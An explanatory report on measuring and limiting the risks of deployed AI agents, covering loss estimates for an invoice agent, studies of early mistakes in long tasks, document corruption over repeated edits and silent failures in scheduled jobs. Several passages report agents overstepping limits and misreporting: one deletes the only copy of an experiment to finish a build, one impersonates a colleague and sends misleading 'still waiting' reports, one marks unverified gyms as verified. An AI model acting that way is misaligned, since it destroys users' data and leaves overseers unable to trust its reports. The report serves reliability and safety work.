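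Severity grades also compress the differences that matter most. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has a language model read the record of a run and rate each error from 0 to 10. If one error costs £3,600 and another £900,000, the second is 250 times as expensive, but a ten-point scale can't show a difference that large.

### Three errors by the invoice agent

Most of the invoice agent's possible harm is financial, so the company can skip the grades and use pounds:

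expected loss per year = occurrences per year × cost of each occurrence

Suppose a company considers three errors (the figures are invented). The first is the discount mistake. Four times a year, a supplier introduces terms that the agent misreads, and the company loses £120 a day until somebody notices. If that takes 30 days, each occurrence costs £3,600. In the second, the agent overwrites a supplier's bank details and payments go to a stranger. In the third, the agent deletes the ledger, which it could do if its credential for writing entries also allows deletion.

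| Error | Occurrences per year | Cost of each | Expected loss per year | Expected loss if each stays hidden for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread discount | 4 | £3,600 | £14,400 | £43,200 |
| Overwritten bank details | 0.1 | £60,000 | £6,000 | About the same |
| Deleted ledger | 0.01 | £900,000 | £9,000 | About the same |

The discount error has the highest expected loss, followed by the ledger and then the bank details. The ledger has the most expensive worst case and the discount error the least expensive, at less than a hundredth of the ledger's cost. A company that looked only at expected loss would spend most of its effort on overpayments, and might go bankrupt when the ledger disappeared. If it looked only at the worst case, it would do nothing to stop losing £14,400 a year.

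Only the discount error's damage depends strongly on how long detection takes. The other two errors would rarely stay hidden for 90 days, because an unpaid supplier complains and staff find an empty ledger as soon as they open it. Most of the damage is done by then, so finding either error a day earlier would save little. Correcting the agent doesn't reverse the loss in any of the three cases. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) makes a similar point about changes to an agent's instructions, tools or model. Each change is easy to reverse, but restoring the old version doesn't undo the answers and tool calls made in the meantime.

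Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst years, falls between the two rankings. Counting only the two rare errors, the worst 5 years in 100 include roughly one with the ledger deletion and four with a bank-details error, so the average loss is (£900,000 + 4 × £60,000) ÷ 5 = £228,000. This is a better guide to how much cash to hold in reserve than the company's expected annual loss of £29,400.

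Insurance treats the three errors differently again. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, estimate an insurer's expected payment for an agent's mistake as

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

where p is the probability of a claim, v reflects how clearly the agent's actions caused the loss, ρ is the share the customer bears, and E means the average over possible losses S. The insurer pays only the part of a loss above the deductible D, and never more than the limit C. Suppose the company's policy has a deductible of £5,000 and a limit of £250,000, ρ is 0 and the cause is always clear. The discount errors, at £3,600 each, never reach the deductible. The insurer expects to pay £5,500 a year for bank details and £2,500 for the ledger, which leaves the company with £21,400 of its £29,400 expected loss. It also leaves the company with £650,000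 to find if the ledger goes. Xu and colleagues based their own severities on scenarios and 31 public cases, because insurers have not yet published closed claims for agents.

### Probabilities that nobody has measured

One objection is that the rate for the ledger deletion is a guess. A rate of 0.01 a year means once a century, and no company has run an agent for anywhere near that long. Nagaraj and Lee note that there is little data on harmful actions and that the rates change over time, so even a long history without harmful actions may be little help in predicting how next year's model will behave.

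A range is a better estimate here than a single figure. If the true rate of deletions is between 0.001 and 0.1 a year, the expected loss is between £900 and £90,000 a year, and the deletion could be the least important of the three errors or by far the most important. Its expected loss exceeds the discount error's £14,400 a year if the rate is above £14,400 ÷ £900,000 = 0.016 a year, or about once in 62 years. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, the company would need about 187 agent-years without a deletion. It should therefore treat the ledger as at least as urgent as the discounts, even without knowing the rate.

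Scenario tests in a copy of the system can narrow the range. The company can split the rate into how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the agent then does damage. If the agent loses access to the ledger twice a year, and in 1 case out of 200 responds by deleting and recreating it, the rate is 2 × 1/200 = 0.01 deletions a year. The company can get the first number from its logs and estimate the second by repeatedly cutting off the agent's access in the copy. If the agent never deleted the ledger in about 600 runs, the company could say with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 200.

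A handful of tests would not be enough. In Khurdi's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task. At that rate, a single test would miss the problem 84% of the time, and a tester would need about 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. No task led to damage in every run, whereas an agent failed many of METR's software tasks every time. However, Khurdi deliberately designed tasks on which damage would be frequent but not certain, so 5 in 32 is also not an estimate of how often the model does damage in ordinary work.

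The tester also has to compare the whole database, because checking only whether the task succeeded can miss the damage. Three of the models did damage in a total of 20 runs of the approval task, and the benchmark's original checks passed 18 of those runs because the checks covered only the fields the task was about.

Multiplying the average probability by the average cost can also mislead when the two rise together. Suppose that for half the year bank-details errors occur at a rate of 0.02 a year and cost £20,000 each, while in the busy half the rate is 0.18 and each costs £100,000. The averages are still 0.1 and £60,000, but the expected loss is £9,200 a year, not £6,000. Nagaraj and Lee call this "wrong-way risk", a term from banking. A company with a busy season should estimate that season's expected loss separately.

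A cap on the worst case needs no probability at all. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes giving each resource a weight between 0 and 1 for the harm an agent could do there, and each agent a budget that shrinks before every action:

resources available = permitted resources with weight ≤ ceiling − budget already used

The invoice company could set a similar limit in pounds by having the bank release no more than £20,000 to a changed account until a clerk has confirmed the change. The worst case for bank details would then fall from £60,000 to £20,000, whatever the error rate. For the ledger, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that no credential available to an agent can delete backups or shorten how long they are kept. If restoring the ledger from such a backup costs £30,000, the expected loss falls from £9,000 to £300 a year. The discount error is harder to cap, because a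 spending limit low enough to stop £120 a day of overpayments would also stop the agent from paying invoices.

### Errors that many jobs share

The table covers one agent, and a company may run dozens on the same model. Suppose ten jobs each have a 1% chance per year of destroying £900,000 worth of records. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is 9.6%, and the chance of all ten is negligible. If a single faulty model update causes all ten, there is a 1% chance a year of losing £9 million. The expected loss is £90,000 a year in both cases, so a company that only adds up expected losses will not notice the difference.

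More jobs do not spread the shared risk. Xu and colleagues show that, as the number of jobs grows, the variance of the average loss per job falls towards

q(1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)²

where q is the probability of the shared failure. With a q of 1% and a difference of £900,000, the standard deviation per job never falls below about £90,000. Independent failures would bring it down to about £9,000 with a hundred jobs.

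Using models from different developers should reduce shared errors, though probably by less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models, 349 in the largest dataset, and found that they often made the same mistake. Their wrong answers matched more often when the models shared a developer or architecture, and when the models were more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared, but the sample was small and at least one comparison was not statistically significant. Both studies used test questions, so they don't show how often two agents would delete the same kind of record. The loss table should include a line for the shared failure, with its own probability and the combined cost of all the jobs it could affect.

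### Harm to outsiders

The table also includes only the company's own losses. If the agent sends a supplier's payment to a stranger, the supplier may be unable to pay its staff that month. If the agent emails out the supplier's bank details, the supplier bears most of the risk. Nagaraj and Lee find, in their model of cyberattacks that spread between firms, that each firm spends too little on prevention because part of the benefit goes to other firms. The shortfall grows with how far the harm can spread.

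Some of this is easy to add. If a missed payment costs a supplier £15,000 on average, the bank-details error adds another £1,500 a year in expected losses. The company can record this in a separate column even if it would never have to pay it. Exposed salary files are harder to value. Nagaraj and Lee argue that there is no defensible way to convert leaked records into pounds, and that choosing a conversion rate only hides a value judgment in a constant. They propose setting a limit for each kind of harm and looking for combinations of safeguards that stay within every limit.

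For the invoice agent, the company could keep the financial table for payments and set a separate limit of zero on the number of employees whose salaries the agent can expose. The agent would exceed that limit today, because the key on the shared drive gives it access to the payroll data. The company can delete the key without assigning a monetary value to a salary record.

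## Early mistakes that surface late in a single long task

A mistake early in a single long task may surface only at the end, once many later steps depend on it. Sometimes nobody finds it, because the result looks right.

### From the first mistake to the final state

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, on the company chat where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It had administrator rights in the chat.

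| Stage | What the agent did | What would have revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching for him in the directory | Comparing the list of users before and after |
| 2 | Sent its question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex | Comparing the recipient with the name in the task |
| 3 | Reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply | A limit on turns without progress |
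| 4 | Ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the account still renamed | Looking for the code |

The agent never claimed to have finished, but its "still waiting" reports were believable, and a manager who read only those would have waited too. Checking the user list after the first stage would have revealed the mistake before the waiting began. A limit on turns would have saved most of the 22 minutes but left the account renamed. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the name back either, because the name was stored in another system.

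Other runs end with a passing result. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project. It deleted the largest directory it could find and finished the build, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. The directory had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. Checking after each step whether the build was progressing would have revealed nothing wrong. To prevent the loss, someone had to check whether another copy existed before the directory was deleted.

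Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in the runs they studied, and 75% of them were irreversible. Under the labels they used to mark wrong steps, 54% of these actions counted as correct, presumably because each one helped with the task. Such actions seem to be rare in successful runs. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model judged them.

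### When and how agents first go wrong

The study covers 2,518 runs on three benchmarks: 1,851 on command-line tasks, 565 on repairs to real software projects and 102 on analyses of biological data. The command-line and software runs averaged about 30 steps, the biology runs averaged about 10, and the longest run had 200. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution.

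The two annotators agreed fairly well. Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.77 for whether a run went wrong and 0.73 for where it went wrong. They found a first mistake in 1,122 runs.

A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and command-line runs into categories. Errors of reasoning and planning, such as a false assumption or a strategy that could not work, made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeats of a command that had already failed, made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. The model classified only 35% of the faulty actions as new mistakes and the rest as consequences of earlier ones. A reviewer can easily spot an invalid command, but correcting it often doesn't correct the false assumption that led to it.

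How early the first mistake comes depends on the task. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 runs of coding agents in *Failure as a Process* and found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. Wang and colleagues found that failures typically began 18% of the way through a run and became visible another 67% of the run later. In the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from their data, the median first mistake in failed command-line runs was at step 7, and the median run had 24 steps. In software repairs, it was at step 14 of 23. Definitions may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues look for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, even if it was only a wrong assumption in a plan.

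### How a mistake spreads and drops out of sight

In the software runs, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the command-line runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap is probably due to task difficulty, because hard tasks produce more wrong steps throughout. Wang and colleagues cite better evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes. When researchers inserted wrong outputs into a model's history, its later answers became less accurate.

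The same rates imply that most bursts of wrong steps are short. If the chance that a wrong step is followed by another is 40.4%, a burst lasts an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.404) = 1.7 steps, and at 58.1% it lasts 2.4. After the burst, the agent returns to steps that are reasonable in themselves but may rely on something false. Suppose the invoice company has an agent prepare its year-end accounts in one run of 60 steps. The agent could misread an exchange rate in step 5 and then add up the converted amounts without making another mistake.

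The last step is a poor guide to whether a run has failed. About 84% of the failed software and command-line runs ended on a step labelled as correct, and Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent. That figure overstates how often a run makes a wrong step and later ends on a correct one, because 43% of all failed runs had no step labelled as wrong and so counted as silent automatically. Excluding those runs, roughly 40% of the failed software runs and just under 80% of the failed command-line runs ended on a step labelled as correct.

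Rahman and colleagues think the failures in which annotators found no wrong step build up from several weak decisions. A reviewer who judged these runs one step at a time, by the annotators' standard, would approve every step.

### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

After their first mistake, agents failed the task in 69.5% of runs. They never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of runs, and in 72.6% they went on to new actions or declared the task done. All three outcomes occurred together in 13.7% of runs. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake about one time in seven.

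Agents working on software projects overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Agents at the command line usually noticed theirs but solved only 19% of tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. Software projects have tests that reveal a problem and confirm when it is fixed. At the command line, an agent may know that something is wrong but have no way to tell whether its correction worked. In the few science runs, agents tended to miss their mistakes and fail the task.

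Within each kind of task, agents that noticed the mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't, with a gap of at most two percentage points. Rahman and colleagues call their results on noticing and recovery directional because the samples are smaller. If the pattern holds, telling an agent to "double-check your work" will achieve little unless it also has something reliable to check against. The year-end accounts are closer to a software project in this respect, since the agent can check many of the figures against the bank statements.

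Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. For each run, they recorded where the error began, how it spread, whether anyone detected it, the response and the consequence. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but an agent acted on that evidence in only 7 of them. In another 19, an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

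An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief, so it returned to the same loop.

The study has no successful runs for comparison. Agents may ignore just as much contrary evidence when they succeed, and a reader who knows a run failed will find contradictions more easily.

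### Documents that change over many edits

An agent that works on the same document for a long time can damage parts of it that nobody asked it to change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, measured this with pairs of edits that cancel out. In one pair, the model split a nonprofit's accounting ledger into a file for each expense category, then, in a separate session, merged the files back into one ledger in date order. A model that made no mistakes would return the original ledger.

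The researchers chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, for documents from 52 professional fields and scored how closely each result matched the original. The scoring compared meaning, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg in a recipe did not lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowered it a lot. In the table below, a large loss is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Chains with at least one large loss |
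|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% |

Across all 19 models, documents lost half their score on average. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a company that compared them in a short trial would have learned little about how they handle long jobs. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

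Large losses caused about 80% of the damage, and many round trips left the document nearly intact, so a manager who inspected one random edit would probably find nothing wrong. The stronger models tended to alter content, while weaker ones mostly deleted it. After the ledger edit, counting the entries would reveal a deletion but not a changed amount. Comparing the totals as well would reveal most changed amounts, but neither check would reveal a wrong date.

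Laban and colleagues say the errors compound, but the losses get smaller with later round trips. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the last. It also did much worse on longer documents. After 20 edits, it scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Giving four models tools for editing files and running code lowered their scores by an average of 6 points, although the tool setup was basic.

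Newer models would probably do better, since OpenAI's score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between two tested models 16 months apart. The test is also harsher than most office work, because people rarely have a model reorganise a whole document 20 times without looking at it. An agent that maintains a long report or a set of accounts over many sessions might come close to those conditions.

### What checks along the way would catch

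Wang and colleagues also recorded which kinds of check could have detected the error in each of their 95 failed runs and acted on the affected part of the system. The examples in the table apply these checks to the year-end accounts.

| Check | Example | Failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge reads evidence the agent did not use | A second model compares the accounts with the bank statements | 74% |
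| The task and its limits are fixed at the start | The agent cannot drop a subsidiary from the accounts | 67% |
| The agent confirms a belief before acting on it | It looks up the exchange rate again | 43% |
| A rule stops runs that make no progress | The run stops after five turns without a change | 40% |
| Every stored fact needs a source | The system rejects a figure with no invoice behind it | 38% |

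The shares overlap because several checks could have affected the same run. They are also judgments about what a check could have done, and nobody repeated the runs with the checks in place.

Restoring a saved copy of the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have restarted with it. For example, if the invoice company's instructions name the wrong accounting year, restarting from step 1 produces the wrong accounts again.

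Wang and colleagues use a simple model with invented figures to show why correcting errors during a run matters. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of acquiring one. A run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good and a chance r of correcting the error. If r is 0, only about 11% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If r is 25%, about 60% are. If r stays at 0, halving the chance of acquiring an error raises the share only to about 31%.

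### What the checks cost

Suppose a quarter of the company's 60-step runs contain a mistake, which is equally likely to occur at any step. Redoing a step costs £2 and a check costs £1. If the company checks every k steps, and every check finds any mistake made since the last one, the agent has to redo an average of k/2 steps:

cost per run = (60 ÷ k) × £1 + 0.25 × (k ÷ 2) × £2

A single check at the end costs £16 per run on average, of which £15 is rework. Checking every 15 steps costs £7.75, and checking every step costs £60.25. Intermediate checks save more if mistakes tend to come early, because a mistake at step 11 leaves 49 steps to redo when the only check is at the end.

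Most of the saving disappears if the checks are weak. If the intermediate checks miss half of the mistakes, and those are found only at the final check, checking every 15 steps costs about £13.40. The formula also assumes that the agent can redo its work. The company should check before any irreversible step, such as filing the accounts or deleting a directory, however recent the last check was.

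Frequent checks would cost less with a smaller reviewer model. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models to find the first mistake in failed runs, and even the best named the exact step in only 27% of software runs and 32% of command-line runs. They then trained a much smaller model, Scout, on about 1,900 labelled runs. During training, they scored it by multiplying the share of correct steps it recognised by the share of wrong steps it caught. A reviewer that approved every step of a failed run would score 1 × 0 = 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 0.5.

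Scout located mistakes better than the large models did, and Rahman and colleagues used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. The success rate on command-line tasks rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2% when Scout chose, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. In software it rose less, from 75.6% to 78.0%. On biological data, which Scout had not seen in training, it rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

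This approach requires extra attempts, with five for each command-line task, about three for each software task and 16 for each biological one. The company could have an agent prepare its accounts five times in a test copy and keep the best version, but this wouldn't work for paying suppliers, because each attempt would send real money. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a reviewer like Scout could also interrupt a run as soon as it goes wrong, which would suit payments better, but they did not test this.

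### How far to trust labels written by a language model

Much of this evidence depends on language models' readings of other models' work. Rahman and colleagues had two models classify the same mistakes. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.66 on the family of mistake and 0.64 on whether a mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one, but only 0.30 on the exact category. It is therefore reasonably safe to conclude that reasoning and planning errors make up a larger share of the mistakes that start failures than of all mistakes, but a ranking of the 78 observed categories would not be reliable. The people who marked first mistakes also saw a model's suggestions on their screen, at least for the biological runs, and this may have made them agree more often.

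Wang and colleagues used Claude for all their annotations and did not measure how well it agreed with human readers following the same rules. For 88 of the runs, they could compare the step where Claude placed the error's origin with an existing human label for the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs, and in 45% of the longer ones. Some difference is reasonable, because the decisive mistake can come after the first wrong assumption. But the poor results of the six large models are a reason to doubt any exact step that a model names. The broad finding that errors begin early could still hold if the origins are off by a few steps. The figures on ignored evidence are less certain because they have not been checked against human labels.

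The study's most reliable result came from a text search that needed no annotator. Wang and colleagues searched 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, which the Who&When benchmark calls hand-crafted, for signs of a crash. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator agent directs other agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In 26 runs (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and the system crashed. In 25 of those, the scaffolding then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

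The human labels had not revealed that the scaffolding produced made-up answers after a crash. In 21 of the 25 runs, the labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web-browsing agent. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but improving it would not stop the made-up answers. A company can guard against them with little effort by having the scaffolding report the crash and by rejecting any final answer that doesn't match an agent's output in the log.

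## Scheduled jobs that fail without any alarm

A scheduled job can go wrong for weeks without any alarm because, unlike a single long task, it has no final delivery that somebody would inspect. Cloud engineers were studying such silent failures well before companies ran AI agents.

### What users notice and monitoring misses

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) uses incidents at Azure to explain how monitoring can miss a failure that users notice. The paper defines an app as any person or program that uses a system, and an observer as the part of the system that checks its health. A system is in gray failure when at least one app observes a problem and the observer does not, a difference the paper calls "differential observability."

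In some of the incidents, virtual machines (simulated computers that cloud customers rent) had severe network problems, for example because of a faulty driver. The monitoring relied on heartbeats, regular signals that show a machine is running. The heartbeats travelled through a local channel that didn't use the broken connection, so they kept arriving, and no repair began until a customer complained. Similarly, a nightly message that the invoice agent has finished shows that the program ran, but not whether the amounts were right.

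Comparing the two points of view gives four cases. Here the supplier is the user of the invoice agent:

| | Monitoring reports no problem | Monitoring reports a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier notices no problem | Normal work, or a fault with no visible effect | Early warning, or a false alarm |
| Supplier notices a problem | Gray failure, such as an underpayment | Open failure, such as a crash that stops all payments |

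The discount error doesn't fit this table well. A supplier underpaid by £60 will complain, but one overpaid by £60 may not notice, or may keep quiet. Neither side then reports a problem, and Huang and colleagues would not count this as a failure, although the company is losing £120 a day. Silent failure is therefore a broader term than gray failure, because it covers any wrong work that no automatic indicator reports, whether or not anyone complains.

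A crash is not silent, because monitoring detects it as quickly as users do. "Slow decline" describes only how the work changes over time, so a slow decline may or may not be silent. Huang and colleagues observe that gray failures often begin as minor faults and grow until the system goes down. Their example is a memory leak, in which a program gradually uses up a computer's memory. A leak eventually causes a crash that monitoring detects, but the discount error could continue for years without stopping anything.

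Leaving a known error uncorrected is a different problem from failing to detect one. IBTimes UK's *Starbucks AI Inventory Tool Gets Booted* reports that Starbucks introduced a tool that counted milk and syrup with tablet cameras, then withdrew it nine months later. The tool confused oat milk with dairy milk and missed some items entirely. Reuters had reported the miscounts months before the withdrawal, and even a promotional video showed the tool missing a bottle of peppermint syrup, so another alarm would have added little to what Starbucks already knew.

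Researchers define "silent failure" in different ways. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) limits the term to disorder that arises without an outside cause and that only systematic measurement can reveal afterwards. That definition would exclude the discount error, which begins when a supplier changes its terms, and any mistake that somebody spots by reading the output. Counts of silent failures from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

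### Eight weeks of incidents in one system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu, an independent researcher, designed and operates. The assistant has run on a single Mac since March 2026 and communicates through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs collect notes, write digests and do maintenance such as backups, using language models from eight providers. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code) and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with a set of written rules every day.

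The study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June. Each one reached the live system, continued for a time while all automatic indicators showed normal operation, and ended with a full written analysis. The study excludes crashes that set off an alarm, which were left to routine maintenance.

Wu counts a failure as silent if the error signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. This definition is slightly broader than one that requires every indicator to show normal operation. It covers, for example, an evening digest that failed two days in a row with the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because a fallback model provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response explained this, but three programs in succession each passed on less of the explanation. Some people would say this failure was merely hard to diagnose, since an alert arrived. Wu accepts that reasonable observers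 could classify two or three of the incidents differently.

### Five ways an error stays hidden

The incidents fall into five groups according to how the error escaped notice.

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaves differently from the development computer | 1 | A monitoring script stopped for 7 days |
| The code relies on a false assumption | 4 | A component ran without its filter for 5 days |
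| Software discards an error or removes its cause | 5 | 67 checks ran empty code for months |
| The system turns an error into plausible false output | 4 | A digest reported an invented industry crisis |
| Someone skips a step, or a diagnostic tool is itself blocked | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days |

The developers wrote and tested the monitoring script on Linux, but the live system runs on macOS, whose version of a common text-processing tool aborts on certain malformed characters. One night the script encountered such characters and stopped. It did not run for a week because no other program checked whether it was running.

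In the second example, a component searched three places for a file listing the system's jobs, but the file was in a fourth. The component then switched to running without filtering and logged the switch, but nobody read the log entry. All the unit tests passed because the developers had arranged the test files according to the same wrong assumption about the file's location.

The 67 empty checks were meant to catch this sort of mistake. The program that ran the governance checks read each check's code from one field of a settings file, but the code for these 67 was in a field with a different name. The program therefore ran empty code, which can't produce an error, and recorded a pass. The developers found out only when they broke a rule on purpose and a new check passed anyway. A company that counted its checks would have overestimated its protection by about 8%, and it could not have seen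 the problem in the results because empty and successful checks both show up as green.

### An error message that became news

The invented crisis came from a nightly job that looks for common themes in about 290 notes. It happened in five steps:

1. Text copied from the web contained a malformed character, which cut short a request that the job was sending to a language model.
2. The request failed with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
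3. A logging function wrote this message to the channel that carried the job's results, so the job saved a series of error messages as its findings.
4. A second request asked a model to find themes in the findings. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after the company that hosts many AI models.
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

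The most important repair was a three-character change that sent log messages to a separate channel. The model had written something coherent about odd material, as language models normally do. Wu therefore blames the invention on the system that supplied the material, not on the model.

Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". In an ordinary gray failure, the monitoring lacks a signal, but here the user also receives a false one. The user would have questioned an empty digest, but a well-written article about a crisis gave them no obvious reason to check the logs.

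Jobs that read many sources are especially vulnerable. If one note in a thousand contained such a character, a job that reads 290 notes would encounter at least one on about a quarter of nights. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect in data centres, where a request that fans out to many servers will almost certainly pass through the one faulty network switch.

The other three incidents in this group varied. In one, a digest announced a software release that never happened, because the model had received a list of research papers with no explanation of how they related to the user's project. In another, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to change a security setting on the Mac.

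In the last case, a weekly review failed to get an answer from its model, and a simple fallback script filled the report with leftover headings. The status file still recorded that a model had written the report, which looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks. An ordinary script can therefore produce plausible false output, although Wu describes it as specific to systems built on language models. Language models make such output more convincing and probably much more common.

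Wu responded by keeping alerts out of conversations, labelling where information came from and adding instructions not to invent facts. In one job, the kinds of claims these instructions targeted became 53% to 92% less common. The measure counted patterns of wording, such as long chains of causes, so false statements may not have fallen by as much.

### A backup that failed for 60 days

The system was supposed to copy its data to an external drive, but macOS denied it permission every time. Over several weeks, the developers tested and ruled out six explanations, including a faulty disk connection and wrong file ownership. They then found the cause in the macOS log. macOS does not give scheduled programs full access to the disk unless the user allows it.

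The search took so long partly because macOS also blocked the diagnostic tools. For example, a tool that lists open files returned nothing, and the developers' software recorded this as a normal empty result. The tools now record refusals separately from empty results. By coincidence, in the chat incident the model had invented instructions telling the user to grant the same kind of disk access. It had no evidence for this, and the user had asked about something else.

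A silent backup failure does no damage until someone needs the backup. The invoice company expects to pay £30,000 to restore a deleted ledger if it has a backup, and £900,000 if it doesn't. If its backup had been failing for 60 days, the cost would be between the two, depending on how much of that period the staff could reconstruct from bank statements and emails.

Wu calls these 60 days the longest silence in the study, but elsewhere describes them as an investigation. The developers evidently knew about the failure for at least several weeks of that time, so the detection delay was shorter than 60 days. They spent the rest of the time diagnosing the failure.

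### Trigger, amplifier and concealer

Each incident analysis separates three causes. The trigger is the event that starts the failure, the amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, and the concealer is whatever keeps people from noticing it. The table applies these categories to the invented crisis and the discount error.

| Cause | Invented crisis | Discount error |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A malformed character in a note | A supplier introduces a new kind of discount |
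| Amplifier | The job saves error messages as findings | The agent applies the same misreading to every such invoice |
| Concealer | The model's article looks like any other digest | The daily summary counts invoices but doesn't check amounts |

Wu argues that removing only the trigger achieves little, because there will always be another malformed character. Amplifiers and concealers are limited in number and are part of the design, so the owner can remove them. For the invoice agent, correcting the rule for one supplier would stop that loss, but the company expects three more misread discounts a year. Having a clerk confirm the first invoice under any new terms would deal with the amplifier and also work for discounts no one has thought of yet.

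In the study, the developers repaired a program that used a code library without loading it, but they added nothing to prevent the same mistake elsewhere. Two days later, an automated tool introduced that mistake into eight other programs. A safety mechanism that skipped any step with an error hid all eight cases.

Wu recommends turning each lesson into a written rule and then into a program that searches the whole system for violations. No mistake covered by such a program recurred before the study ended in June. That is encouraging, but the follow-up lasted weeks at most, and the programs search only for patterns their authors already know.

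Extra safeguards can also cause failures. After a new job failed to run because nobody had added it to the schedule, the team built a tool to keep the schedule consistent with the official list of jobs. The tool then led to three incidents because the daily audit changed the schedule it was supposed to inspect. The audit now only reports differences. Wu concludes that most of the trouble comes from the connections between simple parts, and that a team should look for a part to remove before adding another safeguard.

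The grouping is less certain than the accounts of individual incidents. The operator and an AI collaborator classified all the incidents, and no independent reader repeated the work. Some incidents also fit more than one group. For example, the dead monitoring script appears both as a difference between operating systems and as a case of nobody monitoring the monitor. The table therefore doesn't reliably show that skipped steps and blocked tools are twice as common as invented output.

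### How long the silences lasted and who ended them

Wu reports silences of between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md. The file name was reserved, but the agent had no way to find this out. When the file contained any text, the software instructed the model to answer with a fixed code word if nothing needed attention. Another program removed the code word before sending the reply. The user therefore received no reply to any message for 13 hours, although each program worked as designed.

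The two ends of the range are only approximate. The same paper describes a nine-hour outage in which three alarms failed, one because a quiet-hours filter suppressed it. At the other end, the 67 empty checks went unnoticed for months. The broader pattern is more convincing. Mistakes in the code tended to be noticed at the next run, while problems with permissions, schedules and monitoring lasted for days or weeks because no test covered them.

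A person reading the output found about 70% of the failures. Typical clues were a digest that seemed shallow, a message that arrived in the wrong number of parts or an analysis that never came. The operator also set aside half an hour a week to use the system without changing anything, and found more failures that way than the automated checks did. Wu suggests the share may be this high because this operator is unusually attentive.

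Reading the output will probably catch fewer errors for the invoice agent than for the assistant. The assistant's digest goes to one person who cares about the subject and can recognise when it looks strange. An invoice with a wrong discount looks like any other invoice, so its reader would have to open the supplier's contract to find the £60 error.

The assistant's developers have also tried to automate some of the reading. A language model reviews the previous day's messages and has found real problems, including an invented claim. It has also had two faults, one of which made it report a complete message as cut off. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up that extends the collection to 24 incidents, focuses on plausible false output because human readers caught cases that nothing else could have caught.

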